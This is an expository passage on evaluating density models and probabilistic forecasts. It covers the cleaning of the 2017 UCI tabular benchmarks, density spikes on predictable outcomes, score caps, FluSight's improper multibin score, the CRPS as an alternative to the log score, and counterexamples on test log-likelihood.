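The standard tests for density models on tables of measurements come from *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray, 2017), which used four datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. Like Uria and colleagues before them, Papamakarios and colleagues rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then dropped columns with discrete values and columns that had a correlation above 0.98 with another. They dropped these columns to avoid "trivial high densities", which would make the models hard to compare. The rest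 of the cleaning varied by dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Main changes | Columns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | One household's electricity use over 47 months | Dropped the date and a column with many exact zeros; added uniform noise to the rest | 6 |
| GAS | 16 chemical sensors exposed to gas mixtures for 12 hours | Dropped strongly correlated columns | 8 |
| HEPMASS | Particle collisions | Dropped five columns with too many repeated values | 21 |
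| MINIBOONE | Neutrino events from an experiment at Fermilab | Dropped seven columns in which one value was far too common, and 11 rows with −1000 in every column | 43 |

Those 11 rows could matter even though more than 36,000 remain, because a model could have put a spike on them in all 43 columns at once. Making that spike a million times narrower in each column would add 594 nats to the score of each of these rows, or 0.18 nats to the average over the whole dataset. That is more than the 0.07 nats separating the two best models on MINIBOONE in the 2017 comparison.

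For POWER, Papamakarios and colleagues made the noise wide enough that a column would probably contain no identical values, but narrow enough not to change the data significantly. Checking for identical values is a weak test, though, because noise narrower than the recording step can remove them and still leave gaps that a model can exploit.

Deleting columns also discards real information. The POWER column with many zeros measured reactive power, and deleting it also removed the nonzero readings, which were presumably as hard to predict as any. And the rules leave a lot to judgment. Papamakarios and colleagues gave no threshold for how many repeated values are too many, so another researcher cleaning the same table might keep different columns and get scores that can't be compared with theirs.

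### What the cleaning leaves behind

Researchers still use these datasets. *Quasi-Bayesian Nonparametric Density Estimation via Autoregressive Predictive Updates* (Ghalebikesabi, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) describes them as the standard benchmark for one large family of neural density models. *Amortized Vine Copulas for High-Dimensional Density and Information Estimation* (Safaai, 2026) tests a new model on all four tables, cleaned and split into training and test rows as they were in 2017.

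Some columns in them still nearly determine others. Safaai measured the link between each pair of columns with Kendall's tau, which depends only on how the two columns rank the rows. The highest value in GAS is 0.89, which means the two sensors rank a random pair of rows in the same order about 94.5% of the time. If the two sensors' readings were jointly normal, their ordinary correlation would be 0.985, above the 0.98 limit. A model could then use one sensor's reading to predict the other's with a typical error of 17% of its standard deviation, and would gain 1.76 nats. The pair can still pass the 2017 rule if the relation between the sensors is curved.

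The scores on GAS suggest that several columns are this predictable. If its eight columns were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the best possible average would be −11.35 nats per row. The best model in the 2017 comparison averaged 10.08, which is 2.7 nats higher per column. A gain of that size would result if each column's typical error, given the columns before it, were about 7% of its standard deviation. This is only a rough guide, because part of the gain must come from columns that aren't normally distributed.

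Relationships that involve many columns also remain. Safaai reshaped each column to a normal distribution, then estimated how much a joint normal model would gain over one that treated the columns as independent. The gain is 0.28 nats per row for POWER but 26.8 for MINIBOONE, although no pair of MINIBOONE columns should have a correlation above 0.98.

A few nearly determined columns can contribute a large share of the differences between models. This doesn't make the benchmarks invalid, since finding these links is much of what a density model is for. Safaai's model builds a joint density out of two-column densities, each stored on a 64-by-64 grid. It was compared with a rival that fits each pair separately. When trained on 5,000 rows, Safaai's model won on HEPMASS and MINIBOONE but lost on GAS by 0.228 bits per column, or 1.26 nats per row. Safaai notes that the grid is least accurate for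 near-deterministic pairs, which is consistent with the loss on GAS but doesn't prove the cause.

Boston, a smaller dataset that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used, looks more suspicious. It has 506 rows and 13 columns, and average log scores on it ran from −56.0 to +14.8, a far wider range than on most of their other small datasets. Two of the models differed only in whether all columns shared a single smoothing width or each had its own. Separate widths added between 0.25 and 1.63 nats on four other datasets, and 18.06 nats on Boston. We would expect this if one or two columns contained repeated or nearly determined values, because only separate widths let a model be very narrow in those columns and wide elsewhere, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Averaging the five datasets would mostly rank these models by their scores on Boston.

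Evaluators also benefit from checking that they have the right files. In the first two public versions of his paper, Safaai tested on mislabelled files. Four contained random numbers drawn from normal distributions, and the one labelled POWER held data from a different power dataset. He withdrew those results and recomputed them.

### Giving every model the same forecast

Instead of deleting the easy outcomes, the evaluator can replace every model's forecast for them with one of her own, b. Model m's total score is then

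Σ ln q_m(y) over the hard outcomes + Σ ln b(y) over the easy outcomes.

The second sum is the same for every model, so it cancels when she compares two of them. The ranking and the size of every lead are the same as if she had left out the easy outcomes. In the earlier ten-variable comparison, Model A is better on the nine uncertain variables, and Model B has a narrower spike on the tenth, which is constant. If she gives both models the same bell curve of width 0.01 for the constant, both score 3.686 nats on it, and Model A wins by its 5.888-nat lead on the other nine. Any other shared forecast that gave the constant a finite score would produce the same lead.

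Equalising the score for an easy value has an advantage over deleting its column from the data, because models can still use the value to predict others. If a sensor reads exactly zero when a machine is off, that zero helps to predict the machine's temperature. An evaluator who equalises the sensor's score, then scores the temperature given the sensor reading, still rewards a model for using the zero.

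When the easy part is a relation between two variables, such as a journey's length in kilometres and in miles, the spike in density falls on whichever variable the model predicts second. If a model predicts the miles first, equalising the scores for miles leaves the spike in place. The evaluator therefore needs each model's density for the kilometres alone, so that she can replace everything the miles add to the score. For some models, computing that density requires a difficult integral, and it is simpler to delete the miles column before training.

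Safaai equalises differently, by giving every model the same estimate of each column's own distribution and scoring only the copula density. A joint density is the product of each column's own density and the copula density, which describes how the columns depend on each other. A model therefore gains nothing from a spike on a common value in a single column, but it can still gain from links between columns. His grid happens to limit that gain too, because a 64-by-64 grid can't represent a copula density above 64, so each two-column density can add at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats. The rival models in his comparison include a neural network without this grid limit.

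### Why subtracting a baseline isn't enough

It is tempting to subtract a simple reference model's score from each model's own, as Metaculus does with its Baseline score. This looks similar to equalising but doesn't stop a spike:

[ln q_A(y) − ln b(y)] − [ln q_B(y) − ln b(y)] = ln q_A(y) − ln q_B(y).

Subtracting the same baseline score from two models' scores does not change the difference between them. In the ten-variable comparison, Models A and B score 1.384 and 8.291 on the constant. After the evaluator subtracts the score of a baseline with a width of 0.01, they score −2.303 and 4.605. Model B leads by 6.908 nats in both cases, and narrowing its spike can still increase that lead without limit. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general rule that adding any function of the outcome alone to a score does not change which forecast is best.

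Giving easy items less weight has the same weakness. Metaculus typically changes the weight of a question that is highly correlated with others in the same tournament, so that one piece of knowledge doesn't count many times. This works for yes-or-no questions, where the gain from an easy question is small anyway. But density scores have no upper limit unless another rule sets one, and multiplying them by a tenth doesn't limit them.

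### Choosing the easy items before the outcomes are known

The evaluator has to choose which items to remove or equalise without looking at their outcomes. Suppose storms occur at random on 10% of days, and one forecaster says 10% every day while another says 90%. Over all days, they average −0.325 and −2.083, so the 10% forecaster scores much better. After a bad year, people ask who predicted the storms, so the evaluator drops the days without storms as easy. On the remaining days, the 10% forecaster scores −2.303 and the 90% forecaster −0.105, which reverses the ranking.

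Lerch and colleagues (2017) called this the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who knows people will judge her only when a disaster occurs can either report her beliefs and look incompetent or predict disaster every time.

The algebra shows what she should report. If the evaluator gives an outcome y the weight w(y), the expected score is

Σ w(y) p(y) ln q(y).

The propriety argument shows that the best report is proportional to w(y)p(y), where w(y) is the weight on outcome y and p is the forecaster's belief. If the weight is the same for every outcome of a question, the best report is p. If the evaluator drops some outcomes after the fact, their weight is zero, and the forecaster does best to treat them as impossible. Suppose a share price stays unchanged in 60% of intervals, and the evaluator deletes those intervals because forecasters put spikes of density at zero change. A forecaster can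 then give an unchanged price no probability and spread that 60% proportionally over the price changes. This raises her density 2.5 times on every scored interval, a gain of 0.916 nats per interval over a forecaster who reports p. Deleting vehicles that turned out not to move would similarly reward a model for predicting that every parked car will move.

The evaluator can avoid this in two ways. She can select on something known when the forecast is made, for example by excluding vehicles that stood still during the seconds before it, even if they later set off. Or she can drop the zeros afterwards if she first rescales each forecast so that the probabilities of the outcomes she keeps add up to 100%. A forecaster who gave 60% to an unchanged price then has the remaining 40% scaled up to 100%, and gains nothing by understating the chance of no change. The resulting score is proper, but it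 doesn't test whether the forecaster knew how often the price would stay still. The evaluator can test that with a separate yes-or-no question.

Cleaning the 2017 benchmarks mostly avoided this problem, because dropping a column affects every row in the same way. The 11 rows deleted from MINIBOONE are an exception, since Papamakarios and colleagues chose them by their values. The exception hardly matters, because a model that knew about the deletion could gain only about 0.0003 nats per row by ruling out such rows.

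Metaculus gives the same advice about its averages over time. If the days a question is open don't all have the same weight, the weights must at least be decided in advance.

### What a cap can and can't limit

An evaluator who wants to keep the easy items in the test can instead limit the scores in several ways, which protect against different things.

| Limit | Highest possible score | Lowest possible score |
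|---|---|---|
| Bell curves with a width of at least σ₀ | ln (0.399/σ₀) | no limit |
| Density of at most M | ln M | minus infinity |
| Mixing a share ε of a uniform density u into every forecast | no limit | ln (εu) |

Mixing in a uniform forecast (the last row) prevents infinite penalties, because no outcome gets zero density, but it barely affects spikes. If the uniform forecast has 2% of the weight, a spike keeps 98% of its height and loses 0.02 nats. Mixing also makes spikes safer to use, since the uniform part limits the penalty when they miss.

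A minimum width has the opposite strengths. With a floor of 0.1, a bell curve can't score above 1.384, but a miss of 5 still lowers the score by 1,250 nats. Forecasters whose typical error is larger than the floor lose nothing, and anyone more accurate does best by stating the floor as their width. A typical error of 0.1 then gives an expected score of 0.884, an error of 0.05 gives 1.259, and a perfect forecast gives 1.384, so improving from the floor to perfection adds half a nat. The limit has to apply to every bell curve in a blend, because otherwise the blend can include a spike among wider curves.

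Metaculus keeps probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. For continuous questions, it measures density on a scale where the question's whole range has length 1. It adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast and limits how sharp a forecast can be, so densities run from 0.01 to about 35. If the range is 0 to 1,000, the narrowest bell curve allowed has a standard deviation of about 11. For questions with a list of numerical outcomes, the minimum probability is 0.01 divided by the number of outcomes in the range.

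These limits also cap the effect of any one question. Two forecasters' log scores can differ by at most 6.91 nats on a yes-or-no question and 8.16 nats on a continuous one. Peer scores, which measure a forecaster's lead over the others, can reach at most 691 on a yes-or-no question and 408 on a continuous one. At 100 points per nat, 8.16 nats would give 816, so the site evidently halves Peer scores on continuous questions.

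A cap limits the reward for each easy item, but the total reward can still grow with the number of easy items. With a maximum density of 35, Model B can gain at most 2.172 nats over Model A's bell curve of width 0.1 on the constant, and Model A wins the ten-variable comparison by 3.716 nats. If the data had three such constants instead of one, Model B could gain 6.515 nats on them and win again. An evaluator with many easy items therefore needs a lower cap or has to remove some of the items first.

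### What caps do to honest reports

Forecasters respond to a cap, and some caps reward reports that differ from their beliefs. Take a 2% uniform mixture on yes-or-no questions. If a forecaster submits q, the evaluator scores

q′ = 0.98q + 0.01.

The log score rewards her for making q′ equal to her belief, so if she believes 90%, she should submit (0.90 − 0.01)/0.98, or 90.8%.

| Belief | Best submission | Forecast that is scored |
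|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 90% |
| 95% | 95.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 100% | 99% |

A forecaster who ignores the mixture and submits 90% loses only 0.0003 nats on average, so few people would bother to correct for it. The harm is to readers of the raw submissions, who can't tell a belief of 99% from near certainty, because both lead to a submission of 100%. The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by showing each forecaster the mixed forecast before she submits and publishing that version. Metaculus adds a uniform density to each forecast and describes its score as proper. This is right if "forecast" means the curve after the addition, but if it means the curve before, a forecaster gains slightly by allowing for the extra 0.01.

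A density cap can distort reports much more. Suppose the evaluator scores any density above M as if it were M. Height above M is then wasted, and the forecaster should use that probability elsewhere. Maximising her expected score under this rule gives the report

q(y) = the smaller of M and c·p(y),

where c is whatever number makes the total probability 1. Her best report has a flat top at M, and everywhere else it is her true density multiplied by the same factor.

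Suppose the density is capped at M = 35 and a forecaster's belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005, which peaks at about 80. The report that maximises her expected score is flat within 2.5 standard deviations of the centre and about ten times her true density beyond that. She believes the outcome has a 1.2% chance of falling outside the flat part, but reports 12%. Misreporting raises her expected score from 3.40 to 3.54 nats. Smoothing the corner where the cap begins wouldn't make honest reporting optimal, because the log score is essentially the only smooth local score that is proper.

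The evaluator can remove the incentive by adjusting each submitted density herself, flattening it at M and multiplying the rest by the right c. Forecasters who submit their true belief then automatically get the best report the cap allows. Honesty is always a best strategy under this rule, though no longer the only one, because different submissions may lead to the same adjusted density.

Limits on yes-or-no probabilities already work like this. If the evaluator replaces anything above 99.9% with 99.9%, she also raises the other answer to 0.1%, so the two still sum to 100%. The limit lowers the expected score of someone who believes 99.99% by only 0.0007 nats, and that person can still submit 99.99% without further penalty. However, the evaluator can no longer tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

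FluSight, a series of influenza forecasting contests run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), truncates the score itself, counting any log score below −10 as −10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out that this makes the score improper. Truncation reduces the penalty when an unlikely outcome occurs but leaves the score for the likely outcome unchanged. A forecaster who thinks an event has less than about one chance in 8,100 therefore does best to give it a probability of zero. The gain is tiny, at about 0.00002 nats for a single event with one chance in 10,000. A small departure from propriety may be reasonable here, since it avoids scores of minus infinity.

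### The influenza contests' multibin score

FluSight also used a scoring rule with a much larger effect on honest reports. According to *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019), teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits due to influenza-like symptoms one to four weeks ahead, in bins 0.1 percentage points wide. They also forecast when the season would start, when it would peak and how high the peak would be. Predicting the exact bin is hard, and for a health official a forecast that misses by one bin is about as good. The contests therefore gave credit for nearby bins as well. *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data* (2019) writes the score as

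ln (probability that the forecast gave to values within w of the outcome).

Johannes Bracher showed in a 2019 letter that this multibin score is improper. It amounts to an ordinary log score for a blurred forecast, in which each bin's probability is spread over its neighbours. The forecaster wants the blurred version to match her beliefs, so she has an incentive to submit a forecast sharper than those beliefs. The same incentive arises when an evaluator adds noise to the forecasts but not to the outcomes.

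Suppose a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to fall in any of five weeks, and the score accepts an error of one week.

| Week of the peak | Honest report | Probability counted | Best report | Probability counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 20% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 20% | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Expected score | | −0.673 | | −0.555 |

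The best report has two peaks that aren't in her beliefs, and it gives week 6 zero probability although she thinks it as likely as any other week. The effect is stronger when her belief is narrower. If she gives 25%, 50% and 25% to weeks 5, 6 and 7, an honest report averages −0.144, but putting 100% on week 6 scores a perfect 0 whichever of the three weeks occurs. Fitting a model by maximising the multibin score would push it towards the same reports, even if no team meant to cheat.

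The organisers defended the score in a published reply, arguing that public health officials could interpret it. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* explains that the score was meant to measure "accuracy of practical significance" and that practitioners find it easier to understand than the ordinary log score. It is reasonable to tell officials how much probability an existing forecast gave to values near the outcome. But when teams compete on that measure, officials may receive forecasts that are too confident or have the wrong shape.

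The contests dropped the multibin score after the 2018/19 season. They could have kept some tolerance for small errors while still rewarding honest forecasts. One way is to merge the bins into wider ones, fixed in advance, and use the ordinary log score, although a forecast that narrowly misses across a bin edge then gets no credit for being close. Another is to add random noise to the outcomes as well as blurring the forecasts. In the example above, the evaluator would move the recorded peak by −1, 0 or +1 weeks at random, then score the blurred forecast on the result.

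## Scores that stay finite on predictable outcomes

An evaluator can also replace the log score without changing the data or the forecasts. When outcomes are numbers, the usual replacement is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as the most popular score for such outcomes in meteorology. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0, the best possible score, so a forecaster gains very little by narrowing a spike of probability on a predictable outcome.

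### How the CRPS works

Write F(x) for the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of x or less. Then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y was x or less, and 0 otherwise. Each threshold x poses a yes-or-no question, such as "will the temperature be at most 14.5°C?" The squared gap between the forecast probability and the answer is the Brier score for that question, and the CRPS adds up these gaps over all thresholds. The result is in the units of the outcome.

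If a forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 14 and 16°C and the temperature is 15°C, her CRPS is about 0.167°C. She would have scored 0 if she had named 15°C with certainty, and 1°C, her absolute error, if she had named 16°C with certainty, because the gap between the forecast and observed cumulative distributions would have been 1 at every threshold between 15 and 16°C.

An equivalent formula is

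CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. On its own it would reward a forecaster for naming a single value, and the second term corrects this by giving credit for spread.

This version needs only draws, which suits weather forecasters who run a simulation several times. If three runs give 14, 15 and 17°C and the outcome is 16°C, the average distance to the outcome is 1.333 and half the average distance between draws is 0.667. The CRPS is the difference, 0.667°C. As scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* explains, the log score generally can't be computed from such runs without assumptions about the density between them. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) links this convenience to the CRPS's use in training recent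 weather models.

For a bell curve with centre m and width σ, *Distributional regression with reject option* (2025) gives

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − m)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. If the curve is centred on the outcome, this is 0.234σ. Narrowing the curve from 0.1 to 0.0001 therefore improves the CRPS by only 0.023, and narrowing it further can add at most another 0.00002. On the log score, the same change earned 6.908 nats, with no limit to what further narrowing could earn.

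The CRPS is strictly proper, and it remains so for constants. If G(x) is the true probability of an outcome of x or less, the expected CRPS is

∫ [F(x) − G(x)]² dx + ∫ G(x)[1 − G(x)] dx.

Only the first integral depends on the forecast, and it is zero only if F matches G. If the outcome is constant, G jumps from 0 to 1 at that value, so the second integral is zero too. A forecaster who knows the value can therefore report exactly that and score 0. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) points out that this score, unlike the log score, does not require the forecast to have a density.

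### The earlier examples rescored

In the ten-variable comparison, Model A was right about the nine uncertain variables, but Model B got the better log score because it put a narrower spike on the constant. We can score both models with CRPS instead. If a bell curve with standard deviation σ is centred correctly on average and has a typical error of s, its expected CRPS is 0.798√(σ² + s²) − 0.564σ.

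| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each uncertain variable | 0.564 | 0.831 |
| All nine uncertain variables | 5.078 | 7.475 |
| The constant | 0.023 | 0.00002 |
| Total CRPS | 5.101 | 7.475 |

Model A now wins by 2.374, although the evaluator has not changed the data or either forecast.

The CRPS also corrects the ranking in the example where the outcome was −1 with probability 30% and +1 with probability 70%. On the log score, a forecaster with badly wrong weights and a width of 0.001 beat one with the right weights and a width of 0.1. On the CRPS, where lower is better, the forecaster with the right weights wins, with an expected score of 0.434 against 0.920.

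### Overconfidence and rare events

The CRPS is much more lenient than the log score towards forecasts that are too narrow. When the typical error is 1°C, the expected scores are:

| Stated σ | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single value) | no density to score | 0.798 |
| 0.1°C | −48.616 | 0.745 |
| 0.5°C | −2.226 | 0.610 |
| 1°C | −1.419 | 0.564 |
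| 2°C | −1.737 | 0.656 |
| 10°C | −3.227 | 2.377 |

Both scores are best at the true width of 1°C. The log score penalises a stated width of 0.1°C far more than one of 10°C. The CRPS does the reverse, with a penalty of only 0.18°C for stating 0.1°C and 1.81°C for stating 10°C. An evaluator who switches to the CRPS to stop forecasters from placing spikes on constants therefore also weakens the penalty for overconfidence about uncertain outcomes. She can compensate by checking how often the forecasters' 90% intervals contain the outcome.

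The CRPS is also not very sensitive to the probabilities of extreme events. Suppose two forecasts are normal distributions centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the outcome is 6. The wider forecast gave this outcome about 365,000 times as much density, so its log score is better by 12.8 nats. Its CRPS is better by only about a tenth (4.87 against 5.44). The difference in density would matter to an insurer, but economists who forecast growth or inflation may prefer the CRPS's lower sensitivity. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) prefers the CRPS because it gives credit for near misses and is less affected by outliers.

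If particular outcomes matter most, the evaluator can give some thresholds more weight in the integral, and the score stays proper provided she sets the weights in advance. She can also replace the squared gap at each threshold with a negative log score, which gives the continuous ranked logarithmic score. For a bell curve centred on the outcome, this score is 0.954σ, so its best value is also finite when the outcome is constant. For the outcome of 6, the two forecasts score about 48 and 19, a much clearer difference than on the CRPS. This score seems a good compromise for evaluators who care about rare events. However, a forecaster who wrongly rules out a whole range of outcomes can still receive an infinite penalty.

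### Bits, changes of scale and joint forecasts

A CRPS lead of 0.1°C doesn't translate directly into probabilities, code lengths or bets, as a lead in log score does. Du objects that differences in CRPS are interpretable only relative to a true distribution that nobody knows. That seems too strong, because the CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute error, and most people find an error in degrees easier to understand than one in nats.

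Changing the scale can also change the winner, as it did in Du's example of wind speed and wind power. In a simpler example, one forecaster says a price will be exactly £100, another says exactly £320, and it turns out to be £200. Their CRPS in pounds is 100 and 120, so the lower forecast wins. If the evaluator scores the logarithm of the price instead, they get 0.693 and 0.470, and the higher forecast wins.

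Differences in log score stay the same under any smooth, reversible change of scale. This property is closely connected to the problem with spikes, because the score rewards narrowing a forecast around the outcome from a millimetre to a tenth of a millimetre as much as narrowing it from a kilometre to 100 metres. The CRPS avoids this because it measures distance in a particular unit.

The CRPS also applies to one variable at a time, so adding up CRPS values can hide how well a forecast captures the dependence between variables. Suppose two standard normal variables have a correlation of 0.9. A forecaster who treats them as independent gets the same expected total, 1.128, as one who knows the joint distribution. The log score separates the two by 0.830 nats on average. The energy score extends the CRPS to several variables by using the straight-line distance between whole sets of values, but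 it separates these forecasters only slightly, with an expected score of 0.863 for the first and 0.827 for the second.

The evaluator can instead score each variable given the previous ones. The forecaster who knows about the link then averages 0.246 on the second variable, and the one who ignores it averages 0.564. If the correlation were 1, the forecaster who knows about it would score 0. Discovering an exact relation therefore improves the CRPS by at most 0.564 standard deviations of a normal variable, whereas it can improve the log score without limit.

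### Totals that depend on units

Because the CRPS has the same units as the outcome, variables measured in small units can dominate a total across variables. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 1°C for temperature and 100 pascals for air pressure. If her forecasts state these errors correctly, her expected CRPS is 0.564°C for temperature and 56.4 pascals for pressure. Improving her pressure forecast by 1% would then lower the total as much as predicting temperature perfectly.

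A change of units can even put Model B back in the lead. Suppose all ten variables are lengths in metres, and someone re-records only the constant in millimetres. Model A's total rises to 28.4 and Model B's to 7.5. This time, though, Model A regains the lead if its developers narrow their forecast for the constant to match Model B's, and Model B can then gain at most 0.023 by narrowing its own forecast further.

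Evaluators usually divide each variable's CRPS by some measure of its scale before averaging. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) recommends this in its subtitle, "prefer the mean scaled score". A common alternative is to rank the models on each series and average the ranks, which avoids choosing a scale. The choice of scale matters a great deal for predictable outcomes. A constant has a standard deviation of zero, which can't be used as a divisor, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation of a nearly constant variable magnifies differences that may not matter to anyone. Dividing by the smallest error that users care about is safer.

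Average ranks have the opposite weakness, because they ignore the size of each win. The report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares a new model for predicting values in tables with its predecessor on the 101 datasets of the ScoringBench benchmark. The new model had the better CRPS on 85 of them, but the median improvement was only 1.3%. To take size into account, Landsgesell and colleagues, who run ScoringBench, also standardise each dataset's scores across the models and average those. The two methods gave very similar rankings, with an average correlation of about 0.97. Neither fully protects against easy datasets, because standardising across models can also turn a tiny absolute difference into a large one.

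### What log-likelihood misses when nobody exploits it

A high log score doesn't guarantee that a model generates good samples, even if the data contain no easy outcomes. Theis and colleagues describe a blend of 1% good model and 99% static, which scores at most 4.61 nats per image below the good model alone. Log scores for small colour photographs can differ by thousands of nats between models, so a developer whose model led a rival by 1,000 nats per image could blend it with 99% static and still lead by more than 995. If she used memorised training images instead of static, the samples would look excellent 99% of the time, and the score would again fall by at most 4.61 nats.

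Theis and colleagues don't conclude that the log score is wrong. The diluted model is a very poor image generator, but it would restore or classify images almost as well as the good model. Suppose it is given part of an image to complete. If the good model gives the visible part a log-density 10 nats higher than static does, the weight on the good model rises from 1% to 99.6%.

Unlike log-probability, the CRPS penalizes this kind of dilution almost as heavily as it penalizes static alone. If the good model is exactly right about a single quantity, the gap between the diluted forecast and the truth at every threshold is 99% of the gap for static. The CRPS squares the gaps, so the diluted forecast's penalty is 98% of the penalty for static. The same is true of the energy score for whole images.

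A forecast's mean can also be far off even when its log score barely changes. Suppose the truth is a standard normal distribution, and a forecaster moves 0.1% of her probability to a value of one million. Her expected log score falls by about 0.001 nats, but the mean of her forecast rises from 0 to 1,000, and her expected CRPS rises from 0.564 to 1.56.

### Two claims about test log-likelihood

*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives counterexamples to two common assumptions about the average log score on held-out data. One concerns Bayesian statistics, in which a posterior distribution describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is given the data. Exact posteriors are often too slow to compute, so researchers approximate them and assume that a higher test score means a more accurate approximation.

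In two of the examples, the model was a straight line with an unknown slope, and it fit the data badly.

| Data | Exact 95% interval for the slope | Interval from the approximation with the best test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points, with noise that varied along the line | 0.63 to 1.07 | −0.29 to 1.99 |
| 500 points on a curve | −1.96 to −1.79 | −4.46 to 0.74 |

A researcher using the exact posterior would conclude that the slope was positive in the first example and negative in the second. With the approximation that scored best, she couldn't rule out a slope of zero in either. The straight-line models underestimated the scatter in the data. Exaggerating the uncertainty about the slope widened their forecasts, which partly corrected that underestimate and raised the test score.

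Deshpande and colleagues deliberately inflated the uncertainty in the first example. In the second, they tried five values for one training setting of an existing approximation method, and the value with the highest test score gave the worst approximation. They found a milder version of the problem with a correct model and only ten observations, but they expect that version to disappear as data accumulate.

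An accurate approximation to the exact posterior may not be close to the truth. The data in the second example came from a curve whose linear part had a slope of −2, and the exact interval narrowly misses that value. These examples show that the test score is a poor guide to the exact posterior, but they don't show that the exact posterior deserves more trust when the model is wrong.

The other assumption is that a higher test score means smaller prediction errors. Deshpande and colleagues fitted two models to 100,000 points scattered around a straight line. One had the right line but assumed the wrong shape for the noise, and the other had the noise's shape right but a slightly wrong line.

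| Model | Average log score | Root mean squared error | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right line, wrong noise shape | −1.420 | 1.000 | 0.536 |
| Wrong line, right noise shape | −1.389 | 1.025 | 0.548 |

The first two columns of scores are their results on 395,000 test points, enough to make both differences clear. The CRPS column follows from the shapes of the fitted models. The CRPS ranks the models in the same order as the squared error, so the CRPS and log-probability, both strictly proper scores, rank them differently even with almost unlimited data.

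In another example, a model that captured a wave-like pattern had a root mean squared error of 0.355, while a model that missed the pattern had an error of 0.737 but a higher log score. The more accurate model scored lower because Deshpande and colleagues had fixed its noise variance at 1.6, when the true value was 0.1. An evaluator who looked only at the log score would miss that model's better point predictions, which she could keep while correcting its stated uncertainty.

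### Disagreements on real data

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a teaching text, compares seven models of GDP growth that use different combinations of GDP, an index of financial conditions and a survey of professional forecasters.

| Information used | Log score, sign reversed | Rank | CRPS | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial conditions | 2.437 | 1 | 1.661 | 1 |
| GDP | 2.520 | 2 | 2.005 | 3 |
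| GDP and financial conditions | 2.639 | 3 | 2.323 | 5 |
| GDP and survey | 2.788 | 4 | 1.840 | 2 |
| Survey | 2.814 | 5 | 2.213 | 4 |
| All three | 3.160 | 6 | 3.858 | 7 |
| Financial conditions and survey | 3.168 | 7 | 3.405 | 6 |

The ranks assume that lower is better in both columns, which is almost certainly right. If the log score's sign had not been reversed, a score of 2.437 would mean a density of about 11 per percentage point, far too high for forecasts with a CRPS of 1.661. The two scores agree on the best model and the two worst but rank the others differently. The model that uses GDP and the survey comes second on the CRPS and fourth on the log score. Such differences could be partly chance, so the table is better evidence that the choice of score affects rankings than that any particular model is better.

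Scores can disagree much more than this. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which Brier and log score rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. But scores also commonly agree when some forecasters are plainly better informed than others. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) simulated five forecasters whose relative skill was partly known in advance. The log score and the CRPS both gave rankings consistent with the known order, while an improper score put a pessimistic forecaster first.

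The choice of score also affects what models learn. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) trained existing models further on several scores. Training on a score did not always give the best results on that score. On ScoringBench, further training on the continuous ranked logarithmic score improved a model's average CRPS rank from 18.21 to 11.08. Developers can therefore experiment with the training score while the evaluator keeps the test score fixed.

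### Choosing a score for the purpose

The log score suits an evaluator who wants to know how strongly the data support one model over another, how well a model would compress data, or how well its probabilities would do in repeated betting. It also suits problems where underestimating a rare event is a serious mistake. If some numerical outcomes are easy to predict, she also needs a defence against density spikes, such as adding known noise or scoring the probabilities of rounded values. Spikes aren't a problem for categories or yes-or-no questions, and there she can use the Brier score instead if she wants to avoid infinite penalties.

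The CRPS is a better choice when errors do more harm the farther they are from the outcome, as is often the case in scheduling power stations. It is also the practical choice when a model produces only samples. For several linked variables, the evaluator can use the energy score but should test separately whether the forecasts capture the links. If users care only about the mean, squared error directly measures what they need. If they care about a parameter such as a slope, none of these scores is enough. Deshpande and colleagues suggest checking approximate posteriors on problems with known exact answers or on simulated data.

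Reporting more than one score is useful, but the evaluator should announce beforehand which one will decide the ranking, because a forecaster who is unsure how wide to make her forecast might reasonably make it wider for the log score than for the CRPS.
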